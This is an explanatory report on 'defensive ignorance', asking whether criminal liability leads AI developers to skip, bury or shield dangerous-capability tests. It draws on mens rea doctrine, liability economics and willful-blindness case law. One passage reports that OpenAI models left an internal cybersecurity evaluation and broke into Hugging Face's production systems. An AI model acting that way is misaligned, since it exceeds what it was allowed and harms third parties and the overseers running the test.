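# Defensive ignorance: whether criminal liability discourages companies, and AI developers in particular, from studying and recording danger

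## Why might criminal law teach a company not to look for danger?

Defensive ignorance is the practice of avoiding knowledge of a danger, or keeping that knowledge unrecorded, unshared or legally shielded, to reduce legal exposure. Criminal law may unintentionally encourage it because many crimes require a prosecutor to prove that the accused knew some particular fact, such as that a product was dangerous. A company that never learned the fact has a defence that a better-informed company lacks. Most of the historical evidence comes from civil lawsuits and regulators, where the stakes are usually money, and it is harder to tell whether companies would behave the same way under threat of prosecution.

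Suppose a company has just trained an AI model, and some of its engineers suspect that it can break into computer systems. Testing for this would take a few weeks. Meanwhile, legislators propose criminal penalties for any developer that knew its model could hack and did too little about it. If the company runs the tests and the model succeeds, it must either pay for safeguards and perhaps delay the release, or release the model knowing that a prosecutor may one day read the test report. If it never runs the tests, it can release the model and say, more or less truthfully, that it did not know.

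In October 2026 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply to developers who "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and lacked reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A law meant to punish carelessness about known dangers might reward companies for not investigating what dangers exist.

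### Four forms of defensive ignorance

A company can avoid learning about a danger by not testing for it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) raised the possibility that, where liability for a chatbot's harmful statements depends on recklessness or something worse, developers might avoid it by not inquiring into what their models say or why. The argument mainly concerned civil liability, and it was a prediction about incentives, not a report of something developers had done.

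People at a company may notice a danger but not write it down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes advice from FindLaw, a legal information site, which warns companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, the email may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. That warning concerns civil rather than criminal liability. The paper also argues that, without documentation requirements, developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress written evidence of danger.

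**Not circulating** a written finding means keeping it within the team that made it, so it never reaches senior managers, other companies or the public, who could act on it. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked a Senate subcommittee for more public sharing about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Companies also keep such findings to themselves for other reasons, such as trade secrecy, so silence alone is weak evidence of defensive ignorance.

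A company may investigate a danger but have its lawyers commission the work and control the results, in the hope that attorney-client privilege (the rule that protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice) will keep the results out of court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes something like this in cyber insurance. Insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after a breach, and they bury forensic findings for fear of creating evidence of negligence. The liability they fear is civil rather than criminal, and the paper's claim that the pattern will extend to AI is a forecast.

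Not testing is the only one of the four cases that changes what the company knows. In the other three, somebody inside the company knows about the danger, and the company has only made that knowledge harder to prove or use. A prosecutor can still win by finding the right witness, but if nobody ran the test, there may be no such witness.

### The ladder of mental elements

How much any of this helps a company depends on the state of mind that the prosecutor has to prove, which lawyers call the mental element or mens rea. US federal law doesn't define these states of mind uniformly. A federal commission found 78 terms for the mental element in the main criminal title of the US Code alone (Foster 2021, *Mens Rea*). Courts therefore often look for guidance to the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute first produced in 1962. It ranks mental states from most to least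 blameworthy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates with the example of a glass on a crowded rooftop.

| Mental element | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | A customer throws a glass at a rival fan below, hoping to hit him |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result without aiming at it | A customer drops a glass over a crowd, all but sure that it will hit someone |
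| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and takes it | A customer leaves a glass on the ledge, aware that it may fall on someone |
| Negligence | Is unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | A customer leaves a glass on the ledge without thinking about it |

Strict liability applies regardless of the defendant's state of mind. Legislatures tend to reserve it for things like explosives and toxic substances, whose hazards should lead anyone handling them to expect regulation.

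A developer that releases a model without ever thinking about hacking, when any careful competitor would have, is negligent at most. If its staff suspect a serious risk and it releases the model anyway, a prosecutor can argue recklessness. A test report showing the model breaking into one system after another supports an argument that the company acted knowingly. So testing can turn what would have been negligence into recklessness or knowledge, and most federal crimes require more than negligence. Foster describes criminal negligence as uncommon in federal law, with water pollution among the exceptions. Foster also finds that when a statute doesn't specify a mental state, courts typically require at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful.

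A test report also carries far more weight when an offence requires knowledge of a model's capability than when it requires knowledge of harm. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows that their conduct will cause a result, such as a break-in at a hospital, only if they are aware that the result is practically certain. For an existing circumstance, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the person actually believes otherwise. A developer could rarely be practically certain that its model will attack a hospital, but after a week of testing it could easily be aware that the model very probably can.

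Existing hacking law gives a company less reason not to look for danger. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its state counterparts generally require intentional or knowing conduct. That is hard to prove against a company unaware that its agent was breaking in. A report showing that a model can hack does not prove that anyone meant it to. On this reasoning, criminal law currently gives companies a fairly weak incentive to avoid testing for hacking, but a new offence based on knowledge would strengthen it.

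### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind of its own, so American law treats its employees' knowledge and intent as the company's. Under the usual federal test, as described in the Congressional Research Service's 2013 overview *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a company is liable for a crime if an officer, employee or agent committed it within the scope of employment and at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1909 the Supreme Court saw no good reason why corporations should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents". The company may be liable even if it expressly forbade the employee's conduct.

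"Agents" in this rule means people acting for the company, not AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The company's criminal liability therefore depends on what its staff did and knew, not on the software's "intentions".

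In the example, one engineer's finding can therefore count as the company's knowledge even if no executive ever hears of it, as long as the engineer learned it on the job and in the company's service. Keeping the finding from executives would then do the company little good in federal court. It could help the company more under the Model Penal Code and many state codes, where liability may depend on misconduct by senior management. It could also protect the executives even where it doesn't protect the company, because each of them faces prosecution as an individual, usually based on what he or she personally knew.

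Some public-welfare statutes are a narrow exception to the need for personal knowledge. Under these statutes, the leading example being the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a prosecutor can convict an official who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. Not having been told about the violation is not in itself a defence.

### How internal documents reach a courtroom

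In an American civil lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand the other's relevant documents, from formal reports to chat messages, and question its witnesses under oath. In a criminal investigation, a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, can issue a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify. Many regulators can issue subpoenas too. An individual can sometimes refuse by invoking the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a corporation cannot. It must therefore produce even records that incriminate it, unless another protection, such as privilege, covers them.

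These documents are the usual proof of corporate knowledge because other evidence is weak. Executives seldom admit that they knew, and people remember meetings from years earlier only vaguely. An email shows who wrote it, who received it and when, and its author wrote it before anyone had a case to defend. American evidence rules also generally let an opponent use employees' statements about their own work against the employer.

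In *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses as a guide to AI cases, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. Prosecutors could point to repeated warnings from neighbours and professionals and to about 30 earlier incidents. If nobody had warned her, it would have been much harder to prove that she was aware of the danger. In a company, such warnings mostly come from staff and are stored on the company's servers.

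### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

For AI developers, the most likely source of such warnings is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something seriously harmful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says these tests cover cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the kind of autonomy that could lead to loss of control. It distinguishes capability from propensity, which is how likely the model is to use a capability, and describes the science of measuring both as in its early stages.

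Testers have to give a model tools, better instructions and many attempts to find out what it can do. A half-hearted test may miss a dangerous capability that a thorough one would find. So a company could deliberately design an evaluation that looks respectable but is unlikely to reveal much.

A serious evaluation produces a set of tasks, a transcript of each attempt, success rates, notes on how hard the testers pushed, and normally a summary for whoever decides on release. It can also surprise the people running it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had left the bounds of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI said the models showed more autonomous hacking ability than its researchers had anticipated, according to Nairametrics'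 *AI Kill Switch* (2026). After that disclosure, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that such models can hack.

### Civil, regulatory and criminal exposure

Ignorance of a danger can protect a company better against criminal charges than against a negligence claim. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, generally including proof of the defendant's state of mind. In a civil suit, the plaintiff seeks money or a court order and normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable precautions, and failing to test may itself be a failure to take them. Public agencies can also act, as when the Federal Trade Commission brings a case over unfair or deceptive practices. Speakers at a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panel* thought civil suits and regulatory action could both reach AI companies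 for their own conduct, and warned against assuming criminal intent merely because an agent did something unlawful.

According to Dickinson Wright, a nonprofit has already brought a civil suit against OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has brought one against both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's response to the nonprofit relies partly on the technical report it published and on its decision to hold back a model that missed its safety standards. Records can therefore protect a company when they show that it acted on what it found.

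Criminal cases look less likely. Some legal experts expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), and the FBI's director has suggested concentrating on people who build models to commit crimes. A case in Tempe, Arizona, offers a loose precedent. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian there, prosecutors declined to charge the car company and charged the distracted backup driver instead, according to Just Security.

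Where criminal law applies, it adds the threat of prison. Courts cannot jail a company, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that fines are likely to be inconsequential to AI developers, so personal liability for executives matters. A company can budget for a fine and its shareholders bear the cost, but an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to anyone. Hawley told a Senate hearing that developers facing liability would probably give more attention to how they train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That could well be right for executives who will hear about a danger anyway. But the threat of prison gives executives who can still avoid hearing about it a stronger reason to do so than any fine on the company would.

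Which effect is stronger depends on three things. First, ignorance has to lower a company's overall legal exposure, which is doubtful wherever a civil jury could treat the failure to test as negligence. Second, companies have to notice this advantage and act on it. The legal advice and insurance practice described above suggest that some do, though both were responses to the fear of civil suits. Third, other rules must not cancel the advantage. A statute might require the tests, or a court might treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge. Prosecutors can also reward companies for looking, and Justice Department guidelines already count a working compliance programme in a company's favour when prosecutors decide whether to charge it.

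## When does it pay a company not to know?

A company does better by staying ignorant of a danger when ignorance costs it less, on average, than testing and fixing whatever the test finds. Economists compare such choices by their expected costs, multiplying each possible cost by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. If the model has the capability and the developer releases it without safeguards, there is a 20% chance that it causes $1,000 million of harm. A test that reliably shows whether the model has the capability costs $5 million, and safeguards that remove the danger cost $50 million. These figures are illustrative, and all later amounts are in millions of dollars.

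Without a test, the expected harm is 10% of 20% of 1,000, which is 20. With a test, the developer spends 5 for certain and has a 10% chance of spending another 50, so the expected cost is 10. Society is better off by 10 if the developer tests. (Adding safeguards without testing would cost 50, so it isn't worth considering.)

### How the penalty rule changes the decision

If the developer must always pay a penalty equal to the harm, it faces the same costs as society, 20 without a test and 10 with one, so it tests.

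Now suppose the penalty applies only if the developer knew about the capability. If it doesn't test, it can't have known, so it pays no penalty. Testing still costs 10, so it doesn't test, and society bears the expected harm of 20. A bigger penalty wouldn't help, because the developer wouldn't have to pay it.

Courts can reduce this advantage by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, under the doctrine of willful blindness. If they do so with probability *q*, not testing costs the developer 20*q*, and it tests only if *q* is above 0.5. The less likely the danger, the higher *q* must be. If the chance of a dangerous capability is 5% instead of 10%, the expected harm is 10, testing costs 7.5, and *q* has to exceed 0.75. If the chance is 50%, *q* only has to exceed 0.3.

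### Testing and burying the result

A developer can also test, bury a bad result and release the model anyway. If prosecutors have a probability *r* of proving what the developer knew, this costs 5 for the test plus 20*r* in expected penalties. Honest testing costs 10, so burying the result is cheaper whenever *r* is below 0.25. *q* doesn't affect this comparison, because the developer tests either way.

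| Rule | No test | Test, add safeguards if needed | Test, bury, release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty always applies | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Penalty only if the developer knew | 0 | 10 | 5 + 20*r* |
| Courts also treat ignorance as knowledge with probability *q* | 20*q* | 10 | 5 + 20*r* |

Suppose a legislature toughens the law on willful blindness, raising *q* from 0 to 0.8, while *r* stays at 0.1. Not testing now costs the developer 16, honest testing 10, and burying the result 7. The developer, which used to avoid the test, now runs it and hides the result. Punishing ignorance without securing the records can therefore produce concealment.

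This result assumes that a court won't treat a developer as willfully blind if its buried test stays hidden. It might, because a court that sees no test report can't tell a buried test from one that never happened. Burying would then cost 5 + 20(*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*), which is always at least 5 more than not testing. With the numbers above, burying costs 21.4, and honest testing is the cheapest choice. The concealment result therefore holds mainly for a developer that can show the court something reassuring, such as a weak evaluation that the AI model passed, while hiding the damaging one.

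The threshold for *r* depends on the cost of fixing the problem. Once a test has found the capability, the developer compares 50 for safeguards with an expected penalty of 200*r*, so the threshold is 0.25. If safeguards cost 120, perhaps because they delay the release by months, testing is still worthwhile for society (an expected cost of 17 against 20). But burying the result is now cheaper than honest testing unless *r* is at least 0.6, and *q* has to exceed 0.85 before the developer prefers honest testing to ignorance. Larger penalties lower both thresholds. Doubling the penalty halves the original ones, to 0.25 for *q* and 0.125 for *r*, provided that the developer can pay.

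### Damages that don't depend on knowledge

Suppose victims can also sue and recover a share *d* of their losses, whether or not the developer knew. Even if no court treats ignorance as knowledge, not testing then costs the developer 20*d*. Testing pays again once damages cover more than half the harm (*d* > 0.5).

Damages of this kind also discourage burying, and lower damages are enough to do it. The developer owes them regardless of what its records show, so even if prosecutors have no chance of proving anything, burying costs at least 5 + 20*d*, which is more than 10 once damages cover more than a quarter of the harm. Damages and criminal penalties can also be enough together when neither is enough alone. For example, if damages cover 30% of the harm and *q* is 0.25, the two together raise the cost of not testing to 11, and the developer tests.

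### Can victims prove their case?

The standard economic treatment is Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to a summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability leads people who might cause accidents to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. That matches the rule in the example under which the developer always pays. Under negligence, Shavell found that the outcome depends on how courts apply the rule. In the example, ignorance carries no liability unless the court counts the failure to test as negligence in itself.

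Strict liability encourages companies to study danger only if injured people can win their cases. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, criticises Shavell for assuming that plaintiffs have sources of information other than the manufacturer. Wagner studied American civil suits over chemicals that may cause cancer or other illnesses decades after exposure. In such cases the plaintiff has to produce scientific research showing that the product can cause the illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, and if it does none, the plaintiff often has no case. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance".

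In the example, if victims of an untested AI model can prove their case only a third of the time, the developer faces an expected cost of about 6.7 under a rule of full damages and doesn't test.

Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge". Some states let a manufacturer escape liability if its testing was state of the art, meaning as thorough as scientific knowledge at the time allowed. But the plaintiff typically chooses where to sue, some states reject the defence, and a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short. In either case the manufacturer has no protection, and the plaintiff can use the manufacturer's own adverse research against it.

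Something similar could happen to a developer whose safeguards are imperfect. Suppose safeguards cut the chance of harm from 20% to 5% instead of to zero. Honest testing then costs 15: 5 for the test, 5 in expected safeguard costs and 5 in remaining harm. If the law punishes any developer that knew of the capability, no matter how good its safeguards were, the developer bears all 15 and will test only if *q* exceeds 0.75. A defence for developers with reasonable safeguards would bring the threshold back to 0.5. The Hawley–Murphy bill appears to work this way, since it applies only to developers that lacked reasonable safeguards.

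Wagner's evidence is that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of chemicals in commerce. This is consistent with manufacturers choosing ignorance, but testing is also slow and expensive, and a manufacturer might skip it without any thought of lawsuits. Wagner blames the liability rules only in part, along with failures of the market and of regulation. One comparison Wagner cites suggests that legal demands matter. At least a partial assessment of health hazards was possible for 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which regulators oversee closely, but for only about 10% of unregulated chemicals.

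Regulators could encourage ignorance too. A chemical manufacturer that reported worrying research to the Environmental Protection Agency could expect the agency to demand more tests or move to restrict its product, while a manufacturer with nothing to report would probably escape attention. Only about 17% of manufacturers' notices for new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. In both cases the company risked civil or regulatory consequences, not criminal ones.

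It isn't clear how far this applies to AI. Wagner says the argument may not hold for harms that appear immediately after exposure, because causation is much easier to establish. A hospital hit by a cyberattack knows quickly that its computers have stopped working, although it may struggle to trace the attack to a particular AI model. Harm that accumulates slowly across many users, such as worsening mental health, looks more like the chemical cases. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), argues that liability rules should require companies to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as to disclose what they already know.

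### What happens when companies must disclose?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that forcing companies to publish their results, so that they can't bury bad ones, can lead to less testing. In their model, each firm sells a different product and doesn't know how harmful it is, but can pay to find out. Consumers know the range of possible harm across products, but can't tell whether a firm that publishes nothing has tested. They first assume that firms owe nothing for harm, so the only cost of a bad result is lost sales.

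Suppose that 50 of 100 firms have tested their products. Half of all products cause no harm, and the other half each cause expected harm of 10 dollars. If disclosure is voluntary, the 25 tested firms with safe products announce their results. The other 75 firms stay silent. These are 50 untested firms, whose products cause an average harm of 5 dollars, and 25 firms that know their product is dangerous. Consumers therefore assume that a silent firm's product causes about 6.7 dollars of harm. Firms with bad results benefit because consumers can't tell them apart from untested firms.

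Under voluntary disclosure, a firm can gain from a good test result and loses nothing from a bad one, because it can stay silent. Under compulsory disclosure, consumers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they assume harm of 5. A good result lowers that to 0 and a bad one raises it to 10, so testing is riskier. The firm still gains from testing because it can adjust its price to the result, but it gains less. Fewer firms therefore test, and fewer safe products are recognised as safe.

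Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can be better for society, and they could find no simple condition that decides which. They show that compulsory disclosure could backfire, but they don't show that any actual disclosure law has. Their model also assumes that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information, which they justify by the state's power to compel testimony and documents. They note that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the state could perfectly control how much testing firms do.

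Liability changes their answer only when it is strict. Under negligence, they assume courts set the right standard of care in manufacturing and firms meet it, so nobody pays damages and the analysis is the same as with no liability. Under strict liability, consumers know they will be fully compensated for any harm, so they have no reason to care about the test results. The disclosure rule therefore makes no difference, and firms still gain from testing.

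The people harmed in their analysis are the firm's own customers. A hospital attacked by somebody else's AI agent may never have bought the developer's product, and the developer's customers might not much mind the risk to hospitals. Bad publicity could still cost the developer sales. In the worked example, suppose a published finding of dangerous capability costs the developer 150 in lost business. Testing then costs 25 on average (the original 10, plus a 10% chance of losing 150), so the developer avoids the test even if it would always have to pay for the harm. The same is true for any loss above 100.

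### When a company's own monitoring is used against it

A similar problem arises when companies investigate their own staff. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considers companies that are criminally liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring deters some of those crimes, but it also reveals others that prosecutors would have missed, and the company is held liable for them.

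Suppose that employees commit 10 crimes a year, prosecutors detect 10% of them, and each detected crime carries a fine of 10. The company expects to pay 10 a year. With monitoring, employees commit only 7 crimes, but prosecutors detect 20% of them. The company then expects to pay 14, plus the cost of monitoring, even though there is less crime. If prosecutors halve the fine for companies that monitor, it expects to pay 7, and monitoring saves money as long as it costs less than 3 a year.

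This research is more directly about criminal law than the other work discussed here, although it concerns misconduct by staff, not dangers in a product. In both cases, looking for a problem helps to prevent harm but also creates evidence. By the late 1990s, several areas of American law had moved towards leniency of this kind, according to Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), which compares it with holding companies strictly liable for employees' wrongdoing. Leniency matters little to a company that expects nobody to discover the misconduct. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue that company liability also deters people by expressing social condemnation, but only if governments detect misconduct reliably.

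### Insurance and the limits of payment

Insurance can make ignorance more attractive even when a company would otherwise pay for all the harm. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider risk-averse companies, which prefer a certain cost to a gamble with the same average. If safeguards cost 140 in the earlier example of the developer that always pays for harm, testing and adding any needed safeguards costs 19 on average, compared with 20 for not testing. But a developer that tests will end up paying either 5 or 145, while one that doesn't can buy insurance at a fair premium and pay exactly 20. A risk-averse developer might well prefer the insurance, although society would be slightly better off if it tested.

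This matters less for a large company whose shareholders hold many investments. Insurers may also demand tests before they sell a policy, or raise the premium after a claim. Bajtelsmit and Thistle say their analysis doesn't apply to sanctions that can't be insured because they aren't monetary. Prison is the clearest example. Their result therefore concerns civil damages and some regulatory fines.

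The company may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that liability gives weaker incentives when the injurer might not face a lawsuit or couldn't pay in full. If the developer in the example has only 400, its expected cost from not testing is 8, and it doesn't test even under the strictest rule. Testing pays only if the developer has at least 500 at stake.

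A very large catastrophe creates the same problem for a wealthy developer. Suppose the potential harm is 10,000, safeguards cost 250, and the developer has 1,000. After a test finds the capability, the expected harm is 2,000, so society would be much better off with the safeguards. But the developer can lose at most 1,000, so its expected loss is 200, and it saves money by releasing the model without them. Some of the harm may also be deaths, which the example counts in money to keep the arithmetic simple, although no payment can compensate the dead. If a court awards less for a death than the example assumes, the incentive to test is weaker, however rich the developer is.

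### Reputation, commercial value and executives

These calculations leave out most of the ordinary reasons a company might have to test. An AI developer might lose customers after an incident whether or not it knew about the danger, and that loss works like damages that don't depend on knowledge. If an incident would cost 600 in lost business, not testing costs 12, and the developer tests even without a legal penalty. But customers may be much angrier if a leaked report shows that the developer knew, and the extra business lost gives it a reason to avoid having a report.

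Tests can also be commercially useful. An AI model that can break into computer systems may be good at finding security flaws for paying customers, so a developer may want to measure that skill. Suppose the information is worth 8, the penalty applies only to developers that knew of the danger, and *r* is 0.1. Testing honestly then has a net cost of 2, not testing costs nothing, and testing and burying any bad result leaves the developer 1 better off, so it would test and bury. Commercial value makes a developer more likely to look for a danger, but burying a bad result is still worthwhile only when *r* is below 0.25.

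Finally, the executives who make a company's decisions may have different interests from the company. An executive may earn a bonus for releasing on time, decide against a test, and leave before any harm occurs, in which case a penalty on the company means little to them. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, says that civil liability and private pay arrangements have limited effects on how managers behave, which is one reason people look to criminal law. Even if a rule makes testing pay for the company, it may not persuade the executive who has to approve the test.

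## Can a company be convicted for choosing not to know?

It can, but a conviction is hard to get against a company that simply never looked. In the worked example, *q* was the probability that a court would apply the doctrine of willful blindness to a developer that hadn't tested its AI model. *q* depends largely on whether declining to test counts as deliberate avoidance.

### From shut eyes to a two-part test

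The rule that deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge emerged in English law around 1860, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). English lawyers call it wilful blindness or blind-eye knowledge. Glanville Williams, an English scholar of criminal law, wrote that the law treats someone as knowing if his suspicion is aroused and he deliberately makes no further enquiries because he wishes to remain ignorant. American courts soon adopted something similar. In 1899 the Supreme Court considered a law against willfully certifying cheques that the customer's account couldn't cover. The Court said a bank officer broke this law if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had the money.

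The leading modern case is a drug prosecution. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell, then offered him $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said he hadn't known the marijuana was there, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had chosen not to look, so that he could deny knowing about the drugs if he was caught. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

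Browning (1976), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Jewell*. He reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" many things of which they aren't certain. He also worried that if only certain knowledge counted, drug couriers would make sure they never had it.

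Four of the 13 judges dissented, led by Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court. Kennedy preferred the "high probability" formula in section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. Even if the child firmly decides not to look inside, he is innocent unless he realises that the package very probably contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance. It excludes defendants who were merely "negligent, careless, or foolish".

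The Model Penal Code's formula doesn't require a defendant to have avoided the truth. In a state whose code copies it, a developer that is almost certain its model can hack legally knows that it can, even if it did nothing to avoid proof. Federal courts also require avoidance.

The Supreme Court settled the federal test in 2011, in a civil dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any American patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. Pentalpha had also chosen to copy a model sold overseas, and its chief executive knew that such products usually carry no American patent markings.

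The Court held that a willfully blind defendant must subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". It said this requires more than recklessness or negligence. A developer that releases a model despite recognising a substantial risk that it can hack is only reckless. To be willfully blind, it must believe there is a high probability that the model can hack and deliberately act to avoid finding out.

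A lower court had found against Pentalpha because it showed "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because it required neither a high probability nor any active effort to avoid the truth. The Court still ruled against Pentalpha, finding no reason for its chief executive to have withheld information from the lawyer except to create plausible deniability.

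The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) described this as the first time the Supreme Court had accepted willful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and suggested that the test might apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge. Kennedy, dissenting again, objected that the Court had done this without hearing from any criminal defence lawyers. Federal appeals courts have since used the test in criminal cases.

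### Is failing to look a deliberate action?

Most of the case law on this question concerns the "ostrich instruction", in which a trial judge tells the jury that deliberate avoidance can count as knowledge. Appeals courts decide whether there was enough evidence of avoidance to justify the instruction. Their rulings therefore show what evidence prosecutors need, but not how often juries convict.

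Posner (1990) drew the most useful line, between failing to investigate and deliberately avoiding knowledge, in *United States v. Giovanetti*, a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. A gambler named Janis had rented a house to members of a gambling ring, who took bets there by telephone. The house was just off his road to work, and prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to check on it. Posner said this showed only that Janis wasn't curious. It would have been different if the house had stood on his usual road and he had changed his route to avoid seeing it. Posner accepted that avoidance could also be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will", but found no sign of that either. The court ordered a new trial for Janis.

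Companies have benefited from the same distinction. In *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, Inc*, Kennedy (1985) overturned the convictions of a scrap-metal company and one of its managers for mishandling electrical equipment that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The manager had told an employee to bury some of the equipment, and had once said there are some things "you just don't want to know". But Kennedy found that the remark was about something else and the manager had left many of the leaking devices in plain view. To justify a jury instruction on deliberate ignorance, prosecutors needed evidence that he had deliberately avoided learning the facts so that he would have a defence later.

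In a case closer to product safety, an apprentice working for a large electrical contractor died after touching a live wire on a transmission tower. Wires in that position normally carry no current, and the crew's foreman hadn't read the work order or noticed the insulator that would have given the danger away. A jury convicted the company of willfully breaking safety rules, and the judge fined it $500,000. Sykes (2009), in *United States of America v. L.E. Myers Company*, reversed the conviction and sent the case back for retrial, partly because the judge should not have given the ostrich instruction. There was evidence of deliberate indifference to the facts, but none that any employee had taken deliberate steps to avoid them. (The other error concerned which employees' knowledge counts as the company's.)

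These rulings suggest that a company can decline to investigate a danger without being willfully blind to it. But the same Chicago court has sometimes treated a failure to ask or look as avoidance. In a case reported by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), two gun sellers asked no follow-up questions when circumstances suggested that customers were buying guns for other people. The court thought their inaction justified the instruction. It reached the same conclusion about an experienced shipper who never looked inside the containers he exported, which his customers had packed with stolen cars, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019). He had checked more carefully in another part of his business, so a jury could infer that he avoided looking in these containers on purpose.

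A man who transported money for someone else fared better. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Macias* reports that his duties didn't require him to know where the money came from, so not asking wasn't unnatural. Whether a defendant avoided the truth therefore depends partly on what someone in that position would normally find out.

The court took this further in August 2026, when it upheld the conviction of Carrie Musselman, a chiropractor who had defrauded Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. According to the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), her clinic stuck pain-relief devices to patients' ears and billed them under a code for surgical implants. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost the clinic $500 at most. Six employees separately questioned the code. Musselman did ask the manufacturer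 whether she might be committing fraud, but it referred her to its own consultant, who told her the code was correct. She never asked Medicare or an independent expert.

The court held that Musselman, as owner of the business, had a heightened obligation to investigate such warnings. Her enquiries didn't protect her, because defendants can't escape liability by taking steps "obviously not going to produce real answers". The court added that people need not pursue every possible enquiry. Avoidance remains hard to distinguish from indifference. The trial judge had called the decision to instruct the jury on deliberate avoidance a close call, and the appeals court deferred to that judgment.

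### Three decisions about a test

None of these cases involved AI, but they give some idea of how a court might treat a developer. Suppose it is a crime to release an AI model knowing that it can break into computer systems, unless the developer has put reasonable safeguards in place.

In the first scenario, the developer never budgets for a hacking test. This probably wouldn't count as willful blindness. Choosing a budget is deliberate, but prosecutors would have to show that the developer left out the test to avoid confirming something it already believed. Limited money and time are plausible innocent explanations, and Janis's mere lack of curiosity didn't count as willful blindness. The developer may also have thought the danger fairly unlikely.

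The prosecution would have a better case if the developer's previous model could hack and the developer tested the new one thoroughly for everything except hacking. The developer would look more like the shipper who never opened the containers. If it had publicly promised to test for hacking, prosecutors could also argue that it had a heightened obligation like Musselman's. A message from an executive saying "let's not find out" would help them most. On Williams's account of English law, failing to test could itself be enough if the developer was suspicious and wanted to stay ignorant. But Williams also said that courts should find wilful blindness only where the defendant almost knew, so the difference may be small in practice.

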